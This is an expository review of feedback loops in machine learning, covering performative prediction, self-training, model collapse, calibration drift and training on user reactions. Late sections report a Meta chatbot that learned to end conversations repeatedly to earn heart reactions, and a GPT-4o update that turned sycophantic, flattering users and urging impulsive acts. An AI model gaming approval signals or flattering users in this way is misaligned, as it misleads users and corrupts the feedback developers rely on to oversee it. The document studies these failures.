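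Their own method retrains for several rounds, averages the later models, deploys the average and calibrates it on fresh data. If the result is within a distance $d$ of the stable model, its coverage there is at most $Ld$ below the target. With $L = 0.5$ and $d = 0.04$, a 90% target gives coverage of at least 88%. The method approaches the best possible rate if the loss satisfies conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues. In simulations, bringing the shortfall below 2 percentage points took roughly $107/(1-L)^2 + 97$ cases, or about 200 without feedback ($L = 0$) and 1,300 at $L = 0.7$.

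The researchers also tested the method on real credit records, with simulated applicants who change their details in response to the model. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the old records, fell well below its 90% target as the applicants' reactions grew stronger. The new method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider when the reactions were strong. The experiment supports recalibrating after deployment, though real applicants may react less regularly than simulated ones.

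Juan Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can be calibrated within many subgroups at once, no matter how strongly its forecasts affect the outcomes. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that this does not contradict their impossibility result, because even if a forecast of 50% for a yes-or-no event is calibrated, a prediction set that excludes either answer cannot cover the truth 90% of the time. Methods that adjust the threshold after each outcome also avoid the impossibility, because they guarantee coverage only as a long-run average.

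### Self-fulfilling forecasts in medicine

Hospitals use models that predict patients' outcomes to decide whom to treat, so the forecasts change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured discrimination improves. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though they are the ones it helps.

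Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. The hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Before the model | After deployment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
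| Forecast, fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Deployment causes an additional one in ten patients to die within six months, yet the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A calibration check detects a problem at first, since patients with fast-growing tumours survive half as often as the model predicts. If the hospital then retrains the model, the new one is calibrated and performatively stable, so the check no longer detects the problem. The records also no longer include any treated patients with fast-growing tumours, whose outcomes could show the mistake.

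A falling AUROC can also be good news if it falls because doctors treated high-risk patients successfully and those patients' outcomes became more like everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what each change in AUROC means when the model has two groups of patients and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one.

| The model directs treatment to | Previous policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
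|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

They supplemented the proofs with simulations over a range of plausible treatment effects and used no patient data. The main results cover only treatments that help on average. Some models were harmful despite improved discrimination, even when the treatment helped both groups about equally, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

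Calibration both before and after deployment does not prove success either. If a forecast matched a group's survival under the old policy and still matches it under the new one, the group's survival has not changed. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This seems too strong if the model led the hospital to stop radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours, because it would stay calibrated and spare those patients the side effects. Their theorem also assumes two groups with different forecasts. In a larger model, harm to some patients could cancel out benefit to others with the same forecast.

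Successful treatment can also bias the data used to train the next model. Suppose doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent some of the deaths it predicts. The new records contain patients with dangerous signs who survived because of the warnings, so a model retrained on those records would give the signs too little weight.

If treatment depends on a threshold, retraining may never settle. Suppose patients with a certain sign have a 40% risk of death without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. A forecast of 40% leads to treatment and a death rate of 20%. The retrained model forecasts 20%, doctors stop treating, and the death rate returns to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar jump in outcomes to show that a stable model may not exist.

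Forecasting the risk both with and without treatment would resolve this case, because 40% and 20% are both correct whatever the doctors do. To learn those figures, the hospital must record who was treated and have comparable treated and untreated patients. Doctors often choose treatment for reasons missing from the record, which creates the same bias as the loan officer's unrecorded questions about jobs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which only some care providers have access to the model. The trial compares patient outcomes between providers with and without access, so its result doesn't depend on whether the forecasts came true.

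## Training on the model's own answers

In self-training, developers fine-tune a model on answers it generated itself. Unless someone checks those answers, the training data cannot correct the model's mistakes. By contrast, when a forecast changes an outcome, people can still observe the outcome and see that the forecast was wrong, as when drivers jam a road that was forecast to be clear. Some developers use self-training deliberately, to improve a model or to avoid paying for labels. A similar process happens by accident when a model trains on web pages that earlier models wrote.

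### A learner that counts its own forecasts as data

The learner that estimates how often a programmer accepts suggestions starts with a uniform prior. After 11 acceptances and 7 rejections, its posterior is $\mathrm{Beta}(12,8)$, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. This posterior has the weight of 20 observations, with the prior counting as two.

Now suppose the learner simulates the programmer. It draws an outcome from its predictive distribution, adds that outcome to its counts as if it were real, and draws the next one from the updated distribution. After 80 draws, its counts total 100.

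The forecast is a martingale under these draws, so its expected value stays at 60%. To find what happens to the learner's uncertainty, let $V_0$ be the starting variance, $M$ the final mean and $V$ the final posterior variance. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and total count $n$ is $\mu(1-\mu)/(n+1)$, so $V_0 = 0.24/21$. By the law of total variance,

$$V_0 = E[V] + \mathrm{Var}(M).$$

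The variance formula also gives

$$E[V] = \frac{E[M(1-M)]}{101} = \frac{0.24 - \mathrm{Var}(M)}{101}.$$

Substituting $0.24 = 21V_0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(M) = V_0 - E[V]$ gives $101\,E[V] = 20V_0 + E[V]$, so $E[V] = V_0/5$. On average, the learner's variance falls to a fifth of its starting value, as it would with 80 real observations. The other four fifths of $V_0$ is the variance of the mean $M$, which moves at random.

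The true acceptance rate $\theta$ played no part in the draws. Given the real data, it still varies around 60% with variance $V_0$, independently of where the mean went. The error $\theta - M$ therefore has variance

$$V_0 + \tfrac45 V_0 = \tfrac95 V_0.$$

The learner's 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{V_0/5}$ on each side of $M$. Measured in standard deviations of the actual error, that is

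$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1/5}{9/5}} = \frac{1.96}{3} \approx 0.65,$$

and a normal variable falls within 0.65 standard deviations of its mean about 49% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of draws.

| Simulated outcomes | Expected posterior variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $V_0$ | 95% |
| 20 | $V_0/2$ | 74% |
| 80 | $V_0/5$ | 49% |
| 980 | $V_0/50$ | 16% |

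This is worse than duplicating the data. Counting each of the 20 observations five times would give 62% coverage, because copies narrow the interval without moving its centre.

*Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a legitimate use for such draws. Its method also treats each resampled point as a new observation, but measures uncertainty by how much the results vary across runs. If the learner kept drawing forever, its mean would settle on a different value in each run. Any single run would therefore produce false certainty, but over many runs the values would follow the original $\mathrm{Beta}(12,8)$ distribution, recovering the uncertainty that the learner started with.

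### Why the draws carry no information

The learner uses the wrong likelihood. It updates as if a simulated acceptance had probability $\theta$, the programmer's true acceptance rate, but the first simulated acceptance had probability 60% whatever $\theta$ was. With the correct likelihood, the draw is equally likely for every value of $\theta$, so it leaves the posterior unchanged.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this for any generator built only from the real data. If $X$ is the real data and $S$ the generated data, their joint probability is

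$$p_\theta(X)\; q(S \mid X).$$

The second factor does not contain $\theta$, so the generated data add no Fisher information to the real data. Someone who receives only the generated data can learn from them, but no more than they could from the real data. A person who judges the generated examples can add new information, because the judgements come from outside the generator.

The same rule applies to a model that acts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns to imitate an expert who always knows which box has the prize. The model isn't given this information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have become equally certain that the prize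 was there.

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, meaning an action that did not depend on where the prize was. The probability then stays at one half until the box opens. As Ortega and colleagues put it, one can learn only from the effects of one's actions. A language model can therefore treat a user's reply to its answer as evidence about the world, but not the answer itself.

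These results concern information about the world. A network may still improve by training on its own answers if it already has information that it uses badly. For example, it might solve a problem only after writing out several steps, and training on the final answer could teach it to answer directly.

### Zero expected gradient

A language model's training loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_\theta(y)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the weights and $y$ is the target answer. If $y$ is an exact sample from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

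$$E_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0.$$

When a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, the average update is zero because those probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 60%. Training on a sampled "yes" pushes the logit for "yes" up by 0.4 times the step size, and training on a sampled "no" pushes it down by 0.6 times the step size. Since "yes" comes up 60% of the time, the two effects cancel on average.

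*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) concludes from this identity that self-training need not make a model more confident. The identity rules out systematic change but not random change. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses the random change for simple models that generate text from word frequencies. If each generation consists of $M$ words sampled from the last one, a word with frequency $p$ has the same expected frequency in the next generation, but its actual frequency varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/M$.

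These changes accumulate. The expected value of $p(1-p)$ is multiplied by $1 - 1/M$ each generation, so with $M = 100$ it halves in about 69 generations. Frequencies therefore drift towards 0 or 1 even though the process favours neither direction. Rare words disappear first. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 words, and if it is absent, a model that gives unseen words zero probability can never produce it again.

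*Break Step* (2026) shows that sampling errors also fail to average out if software replays the same random stream in every generation. Drawing one new random number per generation and sharing it across all requests removes the resulting bias. But in the paper's model, a rare output's variance is then about a thousand times what it would be with 2,100 independent samples.

### Choosing the most probable label

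Many systems output their best guess instead of a sample, and then the errors don't cancel even on average. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the images distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels every photograph "nurse" and is right 67% of the time. If users post these labels online and the next model trains on them, the share of nurses in the data rises. A classifier that labels a random two thirds of the images "nurse" keeps the share the same but is right only 56% of the time.

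Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the labels its models produce match the training data on some statistic, such as the share of nurses, to within an error $\delta$. This must hold for any labels in the training data. Ordinary calibration instead compares confidence with accuracy. The classifier that always predicts "nurse" with 67% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, yet it overstates the share of nurses by 33 percentage points. The random labeller gets the share right, but it would be badly overconfident if it gave each label 100% confidence.

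Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model to a growing dataset. The model's statistic then never differs from the human one by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

One can see where this comes from by letting $B$ be the dataset's long-run deviation from the human statistic. The model adds at most $\delta$ to it, and the model labels a share $k/(m+k)$ of the new data, so

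$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(B + \delta), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, an error of 2 points can grow to at most 10 points, however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of each, the limit is 4 points. Without new human labels, there is no limit. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset, and that the model affects neither which images people upload nor how people label them.

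The limit provides little information when $\delta$ is large. If the classifier that always answers "nurse" supplies 80% of new labels, the share of nurses in the data approaches $0.2 \times \tfrac23 + 0.8$, or 93%. The theorem allows a deviation of 167 percentage points, but a share can't change by more than 100.

### Three experiments with growing datasets

Taori and Hashimoto ran this loop on three tasks, retraining the model in every round. The first task was to classify small images, half of which showed dogs. The dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

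This stability is surprising for a classifier that always gives its best guess. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with a conjecture called distributional generalization. Under this conjecture, a network that fits its training labels perfectly also fits their random variation, so its best guesses across many similar images vary about as much as the labels did. The network then behaves like the random labeller in the nurse example.

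The second task was describing who is doing what in a photograph. The researchers looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels in the dataset were female. Across these activities, about 70% of the labels were female, but the first model labelled 90% of the images female. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the model's predictions became more male. The theoretical limit was above 100% in both cases, so it gave no protection.

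The third task was completing sentences from a collection that includes toxic text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, for 13 rounds on completions that were 80% model-written. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws from the more probable words, with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion.

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, first model | 14.5% | 14.5% |
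| Toxic completions, last model | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, first model | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Quotation marks per completion, last model | 0.6 | 5.7 |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model's output was already less toxic than the dataset, 23% of which was toxic, and the loop amplified that difference. The rise in quotation marks exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and they had no evidence that beam search is consistently calibrated.

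They then overfitted the model by training it for five times as long, so that it would imitate the variety in its training data. The final beam-search model used only 0.8 quotation marks per completion. But the model became much worse at predicting new text, and 25% of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence for their explanation than as a fix.

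### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data narrows a model's distribution and removes rare content. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that, for linear models, test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. According to *Position* (2025), published work uses several incompatible definitions of collapse, so the same experiment can count as collapse under one and not under another. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that biased selection of which generated data to keep can also make collapse worse.

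Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a more realistic version of accumulation, in which new real data arrive but nobody can tell them from generated data. The learner estimates the mean and covariance of a normal distribution from everything collected so far. In round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the new batch comes from the latest fitted model. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

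$$\sum_t (1-\alpha_t)\, w_t = \infty,$$

where $w_t$ is the new batch's share of all the data. Any fixed share of real data is enough. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is about $1/t$, so the real share can even shrink towards zero like $1/\ln t$, but not like $1/\sqrt t$.

Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the usual rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly beyond that. If $\alpha$ is the generated fraction, the real data in round $t$ correct only about $(1-\alpha)/t$ of the current error, so for $\alpha$ above one half the typical error shrinks like $t^{-(1-\alpha)}$. Halving the error takes four times as much data when all of it is real, but about a thousand times as much when 90% is generated.

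Even if all data after the first batch are generated by the model, accumulation keeps the mean's expected squared error below twice its starting value. The Beta learner's error likewise rises from $V_0$ towards $2V_0$ as it draws more samples, while the width of its interval shrinks towards zero. A learner can therefore avoid collapse, in the sense that its error stays bounded, and still become severely overconfident.

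### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues measured how self-training affects a language model's confidence. They started with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 3,000 general-knowledge questions. In each of five rounds, the current model answered every question once and then trained on its answers for two passes. The researchers ran the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

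The original model was overconfident, getting 57.3% of the questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%. Any change that made it less confident would reduce its ECE, even if the change went too far. To avoid this, the researchers first calibrated the original model with a temperature fitted on half the questions. They applied the same temperature to the model after five rounds and subtracted its accuracy from its average confidence on the other half, calling the result calibration drift. A positive value means the model has become overconfident relative to its calibrated starting point.

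| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC changed little, and the change in AUROC was within the noise. But the model became about five points too confident, and among its 120 most confident answers, mistakes rose from 16 to an average of 24. AUROC gives all pairs of answers equal weight, so the extra mistakes barely affected it. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, with a clear drop for every seed.

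A user who checks only uncertain answers would therefore miss more errors than before. The drift would have been easy to overlook without the initial calibration, because the raw ECE rose by only 0.015.

### Two sources of extra confidence

Exact self-training does not systematically push a model towards confidence, so Sumit and colleagues looked for ways in which their loop was not exact and found two.

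The loop used top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. If one token had a probability of at least 95%, the software always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds. The effect reinforces itself, because the cutoff removes more alternatives as the model becomes more confident.

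The loop also trained on each answer twice. By the second pass, the weights had already moved towards that answer, so it was no longer a fresh sample from the current model and the zero-gradient result did not apply.

To separate the two effects, the researchers measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Under the standard loop, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds.

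| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard (two passes, top-p sampling) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Two passes over half the answers take as many training steps as one pass over all of them, but the model lost about twice as much entropy per round with two passes. Repetition therefore has an effect beyond adding training steps. With both departures from the theory removed, entropy stayed flat as predicted, though the researchers ran that version with only one seed.

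Flat entropy on generated answers did not keep the model calibrated on the multiple-choice test. The one-pass, exact-sampling model ended underconfident, with a drift of −0.073. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts with high probability raises its confidence, while giving more weight to tokens where its predictions are uncertain lowers it. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

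### What the remedies change

The researchers also tried several methods from other work for preventing collapse or overconfidence. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens the model already gives a probability above 90%. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by a power of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so that confident tokens count for less. Another method trains on two exact samples per question, and the last replaces half the model's answers with correct reference answers.

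| Method | AUROC | Calibration drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
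| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

No method did well on both discrimination and drift. Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and training for a single pass kept the model close to its calibrated starting point but did not clearly improve AUROC. Focal loss and two samples per question improved AUROC but made the model underconfident.

Adding reference answers is the standard way to prevent collapse, but here it caused the largest drift. It reduced the raw ECE by 0.072, which would have looked like a success without the initial calibration. A developer who adds real data to prevent collapse still has to recalibrate the model.

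Drift looked worse when the model chose its own training data. It was +0.046 when the model kept only the more confident half of its answers, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This test used only one seed, and Sumit and colleagues present the result as a warning. Other researchers have proved that a related filter prevents collapse in their setting, so a method can protect against collapse while increasing overconfidence.

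Training on the majority answer carries a similar risk. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method that samples many answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the majority answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were almost always wrong. Training still raised the share of samples that agreed with the majority to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Agreement among samples would have been a useless measure of confidence for this model.

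### Recalibrating without labels

In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage was a shift in overall confidence, which a new temperature can correct. Fitting one normally requires labelled questions after every round, because the old temperature stops fitting as the model changes. They tried a method called entropy matching, which needs labels only once, at the start. After each round, it picks the temperature at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions equals that of the calibrated original model.

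Entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on labels in every case except label smoothing, which trains on softened targets. In that case, entropy matching gave 0.102 and fitting on labels gave 0.081. Entropy matching also worked on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training that model only on reference answers raised its ECE under the old temperature to 0.247, and entropy matching reduced it to 0.057.

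For the standard loop, however, entropy matching made no difference, since the ECE was 0.090 with either temperature. Its benefit shows only when drift is large. Combining it with focal loss gave the best overall result, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same correction. (A temperature can change AUROC slightly because it affects the confidence of different answers by different amounts.)

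Entropy matching assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. That was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed. If accuracy fell from 57% to 40%, matching the old entropy would probably leave the model's average confidence near 57%, and unlabelled data would not reveal the problem. If the model learned something new, the method could make it underconfident.

The comparison of remedies used one small model, 600 questions and three seeds, and the researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They could not rule out that focal loss helped only because it trains the model less. They also tested whether calibration degrades before accuracy, but only one of the three seeds supported this. Accuracy did not degrade in any run, so the experiment provides little evidence about loops in which a model also loses knowledge.

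### When to calibrate

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *Beyond Accuracy*, that models grew more overconfident as they revised their own answers. In most of their tests, a model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and used the feedback to revise the answer over several rounds, without any training. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers became less accurate.

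They then compared three schedules for calibrating the model with an auxiliary network that predicts a suitable temperature: before the first revision, after every revision, and only once at the end. According to the abstract, calibrating after every revision reduces ECE the most, but the results section and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end. The paper plots its results but doesn't tabulate them. Its discussion of the plots describes a markedly lower ECE for calibration at the end and a relatively high one for repeated calibration, so the abstract appears to be wrong.

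Calibrating first presumably works badly because later revisions change the model's confidence. It is harder to explain why repeated calibration did worse than a single calibration at the end, since both schedules finish with the same step. Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating calibration and revision weakens the effect. In their repeated schedule, each calibrated answer feeds into the next revision, whereas Sumit and colleagues use the new temperature only to measure the model's confidence, not to train it. That difference may explain why recalibrating in every round worked for them. A deployed model needs some form of repeated calibration because people use it between updates.

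### Adding correct answers

Many self-training methods for reasoning check the model's answers against an answer key. STaR, a widely used example, generates solutions to problems, keeps those that reach the correct answer and trains on them. The answer key adds information that the model's samples lack. But the training data then contains no examples of the model's failures.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, add the failures back in. Their method, EpiCaR, works in rounds.

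1. The model generates several solutions to each problem.
2. Software compares each final answer with the key.
3. Correct solutions become training examples for solving problems, as in STaR.
4. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes a question asking whether the answer is correct, with the true "yes" or "no" as the target.
5. The model trains on both kinds of example together.

The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds with six models on a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

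| Model | ECE: original | ECE: STaR | ECE: EpiCaR | AUROC: original | AUROC: STaR | AUROC: EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
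| Qwen-3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

EpiCaR improved discrimination for every model, though only slightly for Llama-3 3B. Compared with the original models, ECE improved for three models and got worse for three. The results only weakly support the paper's claim that training on successes alone makes models overconfident, because STaR raised ECE substantially for only one model, Qwen-3 4B.

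The largest improvement in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3 3B seems to have learned mainly to give its answers low confidence. It solved only 8.6% of the problems after EpiCaR training, so giving every answer a confidence of 8.6% would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.078, better than EpiCaR's 0.097.

This lesson does not always carry over to other problems. The researchers tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of easier school mathematics problems. After EpiCaR training, Qwen-3 8B solved 89% of them and its AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.722, but its ECE also rose, from 0.215 to 0.364. With accuracy that high, overconfidence can account for at most about 0.11 of the ECE, so the model must have been mostly underconfident. It had solved only half the problems it trained on, and its confidence may have stayed close to that rate. Llama-3 3B's ECE on GSM8K,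 by contrast, fell from 0.303 to 0.020.

Yes-or-no labels therefore helped the models rank their answers but did not reliably make their stated probabilities correct on a new set of problems. The method also needs an answer key. If an agent judged its own work instead, its mistakes could enter the labels as well as the answers.

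## Training on users' reactions

Most deployed models have no set of correct answers to learn from, so developers often train them on users' reactions. These reactions come from outside the model and can add information that its own answers lack. But they record approval, and users sometimes approve of wrong answers and reject correct ones. A model that learns to predict approval becomes calibrated to how often users approve of its answers, which can differ from how often the answers are correct.

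### Approval and accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Users approve of 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the model learns the approval rate, it gives each answer a probability of 60%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated for approval but 10 points too high for correctness, and training on more reactions will not lower it. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the approved answers, a quarter of the training examples are wrong.

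Let $s$ be the approval rate for correct answers, $f$ the rate for wrong ones, and $c$ the chance that an answer is correct. The chance of approval is

$$a = f + (s-f)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Here $(0.6-0.3)/0.6$ gives the true accuracy of 50%. The same formula corrects forecasts for individual questions if $s$ and $f$ are the same for all of them. Uncorrected forecasts range from 30% for a certainly wrong answer to 90% for a certainly right one. They are too high when $c$ is below 75% and too low when it is above. They still rank the answers correctly, so discrimination is unaffected.

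To estimate $s$ and $f$, someone has to check a sample of answers and compare the results with users' reactions. The correction also magnifies sampling error in $a$, by a factor of 1.7 here and by a factor of 5 if the two rates are only 20 percentage points apart.

The approval rates can also change as the model trains. Suppose its wrong answers become more agreeable, so that users approve of 60% of them, while its accuracy stays at 50%. Approval rises to 75%, and the formula with the old rates estimates accuracy at 75%. The share of wrong answers among the approved ones rises from 25% to 40%.

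Training on approval encourages this drift because the more often users approve of wrong answers, the less approval the model gains by becoming more accurate. At first, raising accuracy by one point adds 0.6 points of approval, and raising $f$ by one point adds 0.5. Once $f$ reaches 60%, a point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points, while a point of $f$ still adds 0.5.

A further problem with weak models is that most of the answers users approve can be wrong. If a model is right only 10% of the time and users react at the original rates, they approve 9 correct answers and 27 wrong ones out of every 100, so three quarters of the approved examples are wrong.

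### Predicting hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of responses get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in live tests.

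The predictor could therefore rank versions by approval, but its raw probabilities were probably far too high. To give it enough examples of Love reactions, the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. Without a correction, a response with a 0.1% chance of a Love reaction would get a prediction of about 10%. The predictor was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

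The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, and tested three versions on live users.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on Love started ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. The 0.95 correlation was measured on chatbots that had not trained on this reward, so it could not be used to predict the problem.

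### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that users' ratings favoured agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In an earlier notice, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

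Before release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, so they have the same weakness as the reward. In the example above, a test like this would show approval rising from 60% to 75%, but not that accuracy had stayed the same. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began the rollback on 28 April. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release, even when user tests look good.

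### What Cursor's threshold means

Under its simplified reward, Cursor's Tab should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, rewards of $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection give a threshold of $\tau$. Jackson and colleagues note that the actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code, so the threshold in use may not be 25%. If the reward for accepting a large suggestion were 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the reward for a rejection stayed at −0.25, the threshold for that suggestion would be about 14%.

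The threshold also applies to acceptance, not correctness. If programmers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, even a suggestion certain to be wrong would pass. If they accepted 10% of wrong suggestions and 90% of correct ones, a suggestion with more than about a 19% chance of being correct would pass.

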